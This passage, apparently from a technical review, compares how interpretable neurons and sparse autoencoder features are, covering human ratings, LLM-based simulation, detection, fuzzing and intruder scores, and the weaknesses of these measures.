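Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their main autoencoder converted the neurons' activations into 4,096 features. Co-author Adam Jermyn then rated 162 features and neurons without being told which were which.

He saw examples from across each unit's range, divided into 11 equal intervals from zero to the maximum activation. He tried to form a hypothesis about each unit, and scored 412 intervals against these hypotheses. The score, out of 14, combined his confidence, how well the examples fitted, how specific the hypothesis was, and whether the unit made suitable words more likely to come next. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that he couldn't form any hypothesis.

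This gap is far wider than any in the image experiments, but it rests on one rater who had helped develop the method. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since the rater could have guessed that a unit firing in very many contexts was probably a neuron. In the later *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), machine-learning researchers recruited from an online AI-safety community also rated features significantly above neurons, although randomly chosen features averaged only 52.8 out of 100.

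The low score for neurons contrasts with the SoLU experiment, in which raters found about a third of ordinary neurons interpretable. Those raters saw only strong activations, a weakness that Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid by sampling the whole range. The two studies also used different networks and scales. Features, too, became less consistent with their hypotheses at weaker activations.

Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict their activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated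 contexts.

The features and neurons came from different parts of the network. The autoencoders took their input from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, while the neurons were inside the feedforward layers. The result is good evidence that the features are more useful to someone studying this model, but it doesn't come from comparing two descriptions of the same activations.

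### Which features get rated, and what they leave out

Researchers usually drop some features before they rate the rest. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the percentage of interpretable features after leaving out any that didn't fire on 100,000 inputs. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, 65% of the features didn't fire on any of 10 million tokens. Leaving out features that never fire is fair, but Bricken and colleagues left out 292 features that fired on fewer than one token in a million, as well as 168 that never fired. Together these made up 11% of the dictionary.

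Choosing features that matter for a task raises the ratings further. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, features the network used for subject-verb agreement averaged 62.3, and those from a second task averaged 81.5. A reader who sees only features from such examples will overrate the dictionary as a whole.

The features also fail to reproduce part of the layer's activity. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's version, the network kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides, compared with setting the whole layer to zero. With a dictionary of 131,072 features and a different penalty, it kept 94.5%, but a person would have 32 times as many features to understand. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variation in activations.

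People rate how clear the dictionary features are, but not the part of the layer's activity that those features leave out. Neurons leave nothing out, whether or not their network is constrained, because together they make up all of the layer's activity. A constrained network could therefore be the better choice even if its units were slightly less clear than dictionary features. A fair comparison would report both how clear people found each set of units and how much of the network's performance that set accounts for.

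### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, which are sets of units that together produce some behaviour. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found circuits of neurons as small as those made of autoencoder features. This challenges one reason many researchers came to prefer dictionary features, which is that they seemed to give smaller circuits.

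They tested how the model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". To judge a circuit, they froze every unit outside it at its average activation and measured *m*, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with everything frozen) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything frozen)

The faithfulness is 0.95 if the full model's preference is 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8, and the frozen model gives 0. The second test was to freeze the circuit and leave everything else running, which should bring the same fraction close to 0. On held-out sentences, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests.

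Two choices of method had made neurons look worse than extracted features. Earlier studies used the outputs of the feedforward layers, after the last multiplication has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's influence. They had used integrated gradients, which averages a neuron's effect over a series of steps between two inputs. They replaced it with RelP, which estimates the effect in one pass through a simplified version of the network.

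A small circuit shows that the model needs few units for a task, but not that a person can understand those units. If a set of photographs contained only cats, a unit that fires for both cat faces and car fronts would behave exactly like a cat unit and could belong to a very small circuit. Similarly, the agreement sentences follow only four templates, so a neuron's other meanings would seldom appear.

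In a case study, Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. So some neurons have a clear role, but the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

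### Features that turn out to be neurons

In some layers, most dictionary feature activity comes from features that closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. They looked for features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of four Gemma models, such features made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary but between 58% and 83% of all feature activity. Early layers had very few. When the researchers retrained transcoders from different random starting points, the neuron-matching features were the ones that tended to reappear.

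This is compatible with Templeton and colleagues' finding that 82% of their features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. They counted features in the middle of the network and weighted rare and common features equally.

The match also helps explain why features get better ratings. In a layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined closely, a feature that matched a neuron typically fired about a third as often as the neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. It was close to the neuron with its weaker activations removed. They also split each neuron into two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, and tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as features with only the strongest examples, but clearly worse with examples from the whole range of activations.

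A threshold could therefore provide some of the clarity that people credit to dictionaries. It is less clear whether a threshold discards anything the network needs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons, the model's predictions became much worse. After they trained a single linear correction to the layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. The transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately, so reconstruction accuracy is evidently a poor guide to what the model uses.

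Transcoders do find some features that neurons lack. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching unit and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 76% of phrases with transcoder features, almost none with neurons from ordinary networks, and 20% with neurons from Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Gemma is only one model and wasn't designed to be interpretable, but its much larger number of neurons may let it dedicate individual neurons to rare features, which otherwise requires a dictionary such as a transcoder.

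## How does a machine score how interpretable a unit is?

Most methods use a language model in place of a person. The model reads a description or examples of what activates a unit and predicts when the unit will fire, and its accuracy becomes the unit's score. These scores agree moderately to strongly with people's judgments. They also depend on which model is used, so a difference between two sets of units means little unless the same model scored both in the same way.

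Researchers score units by machine mainly because human labeling is expensive. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, having people label 50,000 images to test one explanation of one neuron costs about $600, and a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features.

### Explain, simulate and compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that many later methods adapt. They used GPT-4 to study all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model, in three steps:

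1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads only the explanation and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the simulation score.

Suppose a neuron's explanation is "names of fruit", and the test passage has six tokens, "She bought apples and pears today". The real activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 4, 0) and the simulator predicts (0, 1, 7, 0, 2, 0). The real activations average 2 and the predictions about 1.67. To get the correlation, we subtract each average from its own list, multiply the two lists token by token and add up the products, which gives 44. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squares,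 which are 56 and about 37.3:

44 / √(56 × 37.3) ≈ 0.96

A score of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 that they are unrelated. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it. The strongest activations affect the score most. A simulator that predicted 1 for both apples and pears and 0 for everything else would score 0.93, and one that predicted 1 for apples and 0 for everything else, including pears, would still score 0.88.

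The score also depends on the choice of passages. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of seminar notes on the study, Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and based each explanation on the 20 that activated the neuron most. Many neurons seldom fire, so random passages alone can contain almost no activity to predict. The researchers therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random and strongly activating passages. A high score on that mixture means that the explanation accounts for the neuron's strongest activity and separates it from ordinary text. It doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even for the most confident explanations.

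Bills and colleagues checked the score in two ways. First, they replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. The correlation score was a reasonable substitute for this more demanding test. Second, they confirmed that people preferred explanations with higher scores, since GPT-4 could have been writing explanations that helped another copy of GPT-4 but meant nothing to a person.

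### GPT-2's low scores

Most of the explanations scored badly, with an average of about 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. In a summary with the same title as the study, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for models larger than GPT-2 XL.

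Scores may fall with model size because of GPT-4's limits rather than because larger models have less clear neurons. GPT-4 was worse than people at both writing explanations and simulating activations. If the neurons of larger models respond to subtler patterns, GPT-4 may have missed patterns that a person would have found. Elhage and colleagues raised the same possibility about the smaller gain from SoLU in their largest network.

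OpenAI also reported that training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores. This early machine-scored comparison of constrained and ordinary units agrees in direction with the human ratings of SoLU. It may also share their weakness, because an activation function that removes weak activations leaves fewer of them for the simulator to get wrong.

The gap between human and machine explanations has since narrowed. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had people write explanations for 100 dictionary features. On a yes-or-no test, the human explanations did about as well as those written by two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human explanations had a higher median simulation score, 0.36 compared with 0.29 and 0.30 for the models' explanations.

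### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a judge doesn't need to predict how strongly a dictionary feature fires. The feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. They propose several tests that need less compute, two of which have become common.

For a detection score, the judge is given the explanation and five passages of 32 tokens each, with nothing highlighted, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The researchers tested each feature on 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random passages that did not. A high score means the explanation correctly identifies the kind of text that activates the feature. Random guessing would score 50%, and unrelated explanations scored 51%.

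For a fuzzing score, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and says whether the highlighting fits the explanation. For the fruit neuron, the judge should accept a copy of the sentence with "apples" and "pears" highlighted and reject one with "bought" highlighted. A high score means the explanation picks out the right tokens.

An explanation can score well on one test and badly on another. One feature fires on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, roughly "verbs that link a subject to more information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise a linking verb once it was highlighted, but such verbs are common, and the explanation didn't specify which sentences activate the feature. Another feature, which fires on parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator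 had to predict which parts it fires on.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. The low cost of detection and fuzzing let them compare features and neurons on a large scale. In Gemma 2 9B, features from the larger of two autoencoders had a median detection score of 0.74, and neurons scored 0.59 even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, features scored 0.83 and neurons scored 0.53. These gaps agree with the human ratings of features and neurons in language models. Features from an autoencoder with random weights scored 0.54, so very little of the advantage comes from just having many sparse directions.

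Random passages make the test easy in one respect, because they seldom resemble the activating ones. EleutherAI, the research group where most of these authors work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random passages contain the word, so a judge using that explanation would be right nearly every time. If half of the non-activating passages contained "stop" in other contexts, the judge would wrongly accept them, and the score would fall to about 75%.

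Drawing every passage at random would instead make it hard to test explanations of features that rarely fire. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that fires only for mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A random test set would probably contain neither, so the test could not detect an explanation that omitted one of them.

### Fourteen passages per feature

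*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of the detection score. GPT-4o mini reads an explanation and 14 passages in random order, then picks out the passages it predicts will activate the feature. Two of the 14 are among the passages that activate the feature most strongly, two are drawn from its other activating passages, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen, and ten are random. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the fraction of the 14 passages that the judge model classifies correctly.

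With this mixture, a judge that always answers "none" gets ten of the 14 passages right and scores 71%, because random passages hardly ever activate a sparse feature. A judge that recognises only the two strongest passages scores 86%. A feature that scores 0.80 may therefore be much less clear than it appears, and its score isn't directly comparable with a detection score of 0.80 from Paulo and colleagues, who used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. *SAEBench* relies on their results for evidence of agreement with people.

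Researchers usually rate a whole dictionary by averaging the scores of a sample of its features, giving each the same weight. Zhang and Wang object that features don't contribute equally. In the dictionaries they examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input. They also found that the features contributing most were less interpretable than the others. An equally weighted average can therefore make a dictionary look more interpretable than the features that contribute most.

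### Intruder tests without an explanation

A score based on an explanation depends on both the clarity of the unit and the quality of the explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem with an intruder test. They share Klindt and colleagues' view that a pattern can be clear but hard to put into words.

The judge is given five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and their active tokens are highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one, and a similar number of its tokens are highlighted at random. The judge has to pick the intruder, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A high score means the activating passages visibly have something in common that the intruder lacks.

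Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though Claude usually scored lower. Paulo and Belrose had designed the test, and they answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature, so their score for a typical feature has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. A correlation of 0.85 is impressive with that much noise, but it comes from only two people and 56 features.

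The table compares how well the methods agree with people. The ratings column shows rank correlations with people's judgments, on a four-point scale, of how well 81 explanations fitted passages that Paulo and colleagues showed them. The intruder column shows ordinary correlations with people's accuracy on the 56 features.

| Machine score | Chance level | Correlation with human ratings of explanations | Correlation with human intruder scores |
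|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Detection | 50% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Fuzzing | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Intruder (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20% | not tested | 0.84 |

The machine intruder score has an advantage in the last column because Claude and the people did the same task. Fuzzing may do better than detection because, like the human tasks, it involves particular tokens. People saw the active tokens highlighted in the intruder test, and their top rating was for explanations that described the tokens' activation.

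A unit can have more than one meaning and still get a high intruder score. Suppose a unit fires equally often for passages about cats and passages about cars, and the intruder is about cooking. Half of the time, the four activating passages all share one subject or split two and two, so the judge can pick out the cooking passage as the only one on its subject. The other half of the time, three passages share a subject, and the judge has to guess between the cooking passage and the remaining cat or car passage. The judge will be right 75% of the time, which is better than the human average in this experiment.

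The highlighting could also help the judge spot the intruder. Randomly highlighted tokens may look haphazard next to tokens that activate the feature being scored, even if that feature's passages have no clear theme. Highlighting the tokens in the intruder that activate its own feature would remove this clue.

### Labelled concepts in images

The best-known automatic score for image networks needs no language model. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used images in which people had already labelled the pixels belonging to concepts such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, a program marks the parts of the images where the activation is especially high and compares them with the area of each concept:

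overlap = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

The program names the unit after the concept with the greatest overlap, if that overlap exceeds a cutoff. Suppose a unit is highly active on 1,000 pixels and cars cover 1,500. If all 1,000 active pixels lie on cars, the overlap is 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. If half of them lie on cats instead, the overlap is 500/2,000, or 0.25. With a cutoff below 0.25, the program would label the unit a car detector in both cases, although in the second case the unit is polysemantic.

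A high score means that a unit's activity coincides with something people have labelled. A low score is harder to interpret, because a unit that responds consistently to something nobody labelled, such as the edge between an object and a blurred background, also scores badly.

### Replacing the person in the forced-choice test

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) instead automates the forced-choice test, so its machine interpretability score requires no list of concepts. The score uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images are.

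For each of the two query photographs, the program calculates *d*, its average similarity to the strongly activating reference images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The probability of choosing correctly is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)))

where *d*₁ is for the correct photograph, *d*₂ is for the wrong one, and *k* is a constant. If the correct photograph has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30, *d*₁ is 0.30. If the wrong one has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, *d*₂ is −0.10. The difference is 0.40, which favours the correct photograph. A difference of zero would give *p* = 0.5, the chance level. The score is the average of *p* over 20 trials. The researchers set *k* using human scores for 5% of the units in their earlier dataset.

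A unit scores high when the photographs that strongly activate it look like one another and unlike those that activate it weakly. The shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in people can also raise the score. If the wrong photograph closely resembles the weakly activating references, *d*₂ falls and *p* rises, even when the strongly activating references have little in common.

The score matches the human data closely. Its correlation with people's average scores was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units, where noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The 0.98 is probably less impressive than it looks, because the much lower scores with harder photographs make a high correlation easier to achieve. It covers 14 experimental conditions because people judged two of the nine networks in several settings.

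As a stricter test, Zimmermann and colleagues then made predictions before collecting human data. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that people had not yet judged in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The machine scores averaged 0.99 for the high group and about 0.6 for the low group. When 236 people took the forced-choice test, they did best on the high group, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on the low group. The correlation between human and machine scores was 0.85.

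### Scores for 835 networks

Because machine scoring needs no paid participants, Zimmermann and colleagues were able to score more than 70 million units from 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The clearest units scored about equally well in every network. The averages differed mainly because of the least clear units, and some networks had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above chance.

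Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The human experiment on nine networks found no such relation, but it was too small to detect a modest one. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as its accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, some of the scores are lower because the units detect more complex things, not because they mix more unrelated ones.

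Wider layers of the main types had clearer units, as we would expect if superposition results from a shortage of units. However, wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth, so this comparison can't show that widening a layer would make its units clearer.

In a smaller exploratory analysis, the researchers found no systematic difference in interpretability between a network's original units and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. People found dictionary features clearer in Colin and colleagues' experiments, but those features came from matrix factorisation, so the results could differ because of the features or the score.

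The human validation of this measure may not apply to networks trained to score well on it. Training could favour units whose images get high similarity scores from DreamSim but don't look alike to people, so designers would need to repeat the human tests on a sample of the new units.

### An unclear unit, a poor explanation or a weak judge?

A unit can get a low score because it has no clear pattern, because the explanation misses the pattern, or because the judge can't apply a good explanation. Experimenters can't tell which from the score alone, but they can try to find out by changing one thing at a time.

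Paulo and colleagues' examples show that a feature's score can depend heavily on its explanation. For one feature, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation about food and leftovers after reading the passages that activated it most, and the detection score was 0.89. After reading passages from the feature's whole range, it wrote a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 with the same judge. For another feature, related to the word "buffer", passages from the whole range produced the better explanation, with a score of 0.93 against 0.74. Either way of choosing passages, used alone, would have underrated one of these features.

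A weak judge model can make most features look meaningless. In the intruder test, which involves no explanation, the small model Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder 27% of the time, barely above chance, while people found it 65% of the time.

It is harder to show that a low score is due to the unit itself. Bills and colleagues provide some evidence by searching one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. They alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit the simulated activations. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could explain and simulate some patterns in that layer, which suggests that many of the low scores were partly due to the neurons. But the search selected directions that were easy to simulate, so GPT-4 might still have failed on neurons with a single, subtle meaning.

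### Why scores from different years don't compare

Language models improve, so researchers who score units in different years usually use different judges. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three judges, the median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If one team scored ordinary units with Llama 3.1 8B and another team later scored constrained units with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the constrained units could score 0.07 higher even if they were no easier to understand.

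Subtracting a fixed amount from the better judge's scores wouldn't solve this, because the effect of the judge depends on the task. Claude did better than Llama 3.1 70B at simulation but slightly worse at detection (median 0.72 versus 0.74). The effect probably also depends on the unit. A stronger judge has little advantage on a unit that fires on one word, but it may do much better on a unit with a complicated pattern, and one network may have more complicated units than another.

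Studies differ in other choices too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed and varied the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the kind of sparse autoencoder did, on all four measures and both language models they tested. In one model, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the kind of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%.

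Detection was the most stable measure overall. Fuzzing agrees well with people, but the case for it is weaker because it was unreliable even when the researchers only reworded the explanations. The comparison covered only a few kinds of autoencoder, whose features may be about equally clear, as the blinded raters in *Jumping Ahead* found. The comparison therefore gives no reason to dismiss much larger gaps, such as the one between features and neurons.

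To compare constrained and ordinary units, researchers would need to rescore both with the same judge, choosing passages and writing explanations in the same way. They may not be able to repeat an old simulation procedure with a new judge, because the version that needs less compute relies on token probabilities, which providers of leading commercial models often don't release. Researchers can measure how much a judge's answers vary by scoring the same units repeatedly, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does with 1,000 features. Averages over many units are more reliable than scores for single units. For one of van der Ben and colleagues' models, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But when the team drew new examples from the same source, the ten top-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance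 would predict.

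## Does a unit that looks interpretable behave as its explanation says?

A unit that looks interpretable usually behaves only partly as its explanation says. An explanation that fits the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can be wrong about many of the other inputs that activate it, and one that predicts the activations well may not predict how the unit affects the network's output. Researchers have found both problems in units with excellent scores. Some explanations have held up well on new text, though, and the size of the gap between explanation and behavior depends a good deal on how researchers choose the units and the test passages.

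### One neuron, three meanings

The apparent meaning of neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, depends on the text used to examine it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the questions from the website Quora that activated this neuron most strongly were about what particular songs mean. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most strongly began with the date of an event, such as a 1940 air battle. The sentences from novels that did so described people taking something out, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

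To find out how common this is, the researchers used four collections of text with about 625,000 sentences in total. They took the ten sentences in a collection that activated a neuron most strongly, and two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether it contained these sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of strongly activating sentences, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. An experimenter using only one collection would therefore have had good reason to believe in these patterns. But across the four collections, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

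Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this "interpretability illusion" mainly to two facts. Each collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences people might write, and BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest in any given direction therefore tend to resemble one another. If so, a random direction should look about as meaningful as a neuron, and it did. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets of sentences taken from random directions.

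The illusion may be weaker in other kinds of unit. The "neurons" here are individual numbers in the output of BERT's last layer and, like the dimensions of a word embedding, they have no activation function of their own. Neurons inside a feedforward layer do have an activation function, and they might keep the same meaning across datasets more often. Constrained units might too. But a test on one narrow dataset couldn't show this, because random directions also pass such a test. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every explanation on several datasets.

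### How often GPT-4's best explanations were wrong

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL that Bills and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4. For *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose simulation scores were at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the network. They looked for two kinds of error:

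- A false positive is text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron. To find these, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one into a sentence.
- A miss is text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation. To find these, the researchers searched a large collection of text for whatever activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether it fitted.

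On average, the neurons fired for only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The explanations still carried information about their neurons, because a score combining the two percentages fell from 0.56 to zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons.

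A simulation score can miss errors like these because of how Bills and colleagues chose the passages. According to Huang and colleagues, each score came from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is

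1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the explanation would almost always get a perfect score. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found a related weakness in image networks, where people's accuracy fell sharply once the photographs were slightly less extreme.

The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. A neuron that fires strongly for days of the week and very weakly for many other words would have many misses, even though its strong activity matched the explanation. Vague wording also made some explanations hard to test. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 explanations contain "related to", and it is hard to say whether tomato sauce, for instance, is a food related to pizza. The researchers left out ambiguous sentences, so vague wording probably doesn't account for most of the errors.

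### Inputs that a feature misses

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether dictionary features fire for new text that resembles their exemplars. They didn't use written explanations, so a poor description couldn't be to blame for a failure. The test has three steps:

1. Collect 15 snippets of text that activate the feature. Ten come from its strongest activations, and five come from the rest of its range, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen.
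2. Show the snippets to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it to write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the network. The share that activates the feature is its sensitivity.

For example, if a feature's snippets are all about watermelons, the language model writes ten more sentences about watermelons. A sensitivity of 0.4 would mean the feature fired for only four of them.

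Most features did well when Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 from a dictionary of about a million for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of those tested, 1,347 had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these high scorers fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The researchers say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only about 6% of the high scorers. Across all the features, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

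A feature might also have failed because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To check, annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real snippets. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the real snippets, compared with 83% for snippets that did activate the feature. The annotators included at least one of the researchers, but they didn't know which kind of text they were rating. People evidently couldn't see why the feature fired for one text and not for another that looked the same.

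One known cause is feature absorption. A dictionary may have a general feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. Because an autoencoder is trained to use few features, it may activate only the algebra feature on algebra and leave the mathematics feature inactive. A person who looks at the mathematics feature's exemplars sees only mathematics, so they can't tell that the feature misses algebra.

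Strict sparsity seems to make such gaps more common. Among dictionaries of the same size, those that allowed fewer features to be active at once had lower average sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million, and larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity for all seven kinds of sparse autoencoder the researchers tried. Penalizing activity inside a network might well create the same gaps in the network's own units, and rating exemplars wouldn't reveal them.

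These figures describe the easier features, because Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to provide 15 snippets and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

### Why explanations of rare units look too good

Researchers often test an explanation on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the unit. This makes explanations of units that rarely activate look better than they are.

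Suppose a unit is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and a judge who relies on its explanation flags 90% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. The judge's balanced accuracy is 92.5%, the average of 90% accuracy on active passages and 95% on inactive ones. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 active passages and 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so only 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged passages would activate the unit.

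The table shows how this percentage depends on how often the unit fires. The judge's error rates are the same in every row.

| Passages that activate the unit | Balanced accuracy | Flagged passages that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92.5% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 92.5% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92.5% | 0.2% |

This matters for constrained units because many constraints are meant to make units fire rarely. An ordinary unit that fires in one passage in ten and a constrained unit that fires in one in 1,000 could have identical scores on a balanced test. If someone used each unit's explanation to flag the passages where it should fire, about two-thirds of the flags would be right for the ordinary unit, but almost none would be right for the constrained unit.

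Counting rarity itself against the constrained unit would be unfair. Passages flagged using its explanation are still 18 times as likely to be active as passages picked at random. With a good explanation of a rare unit, the judge may also flag far fewer than 5% of inactive passages, since most of them have nothing to do with the unit's subject. For half of the flagged passages to be active, the judge could flag only about 0.09% of the inactive ones.

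The usual tests are too small to show whether an explanation meets that standard. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive passages for each feature. A judge that makes no mistakes on them could still have a true error rate as high as 3%. With the same perfect score on the ten random passages in *SAEBench*, the rate could be as high as 26%.

A better method is to sample from text that fits the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did to look for false positives. In the example above, a tester who drew 20 such passages would probably find at most one that activated the unit, making the weakness obvious. A comparison of constrained and ordinary units should report the percentage of these passages that activate each unit, as well as the misses and how often each unit fires.

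### Good scores from untrained networks

An explanation can also predict a unit's activations correctly without showing anything about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of those models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations with the fuzzing test.

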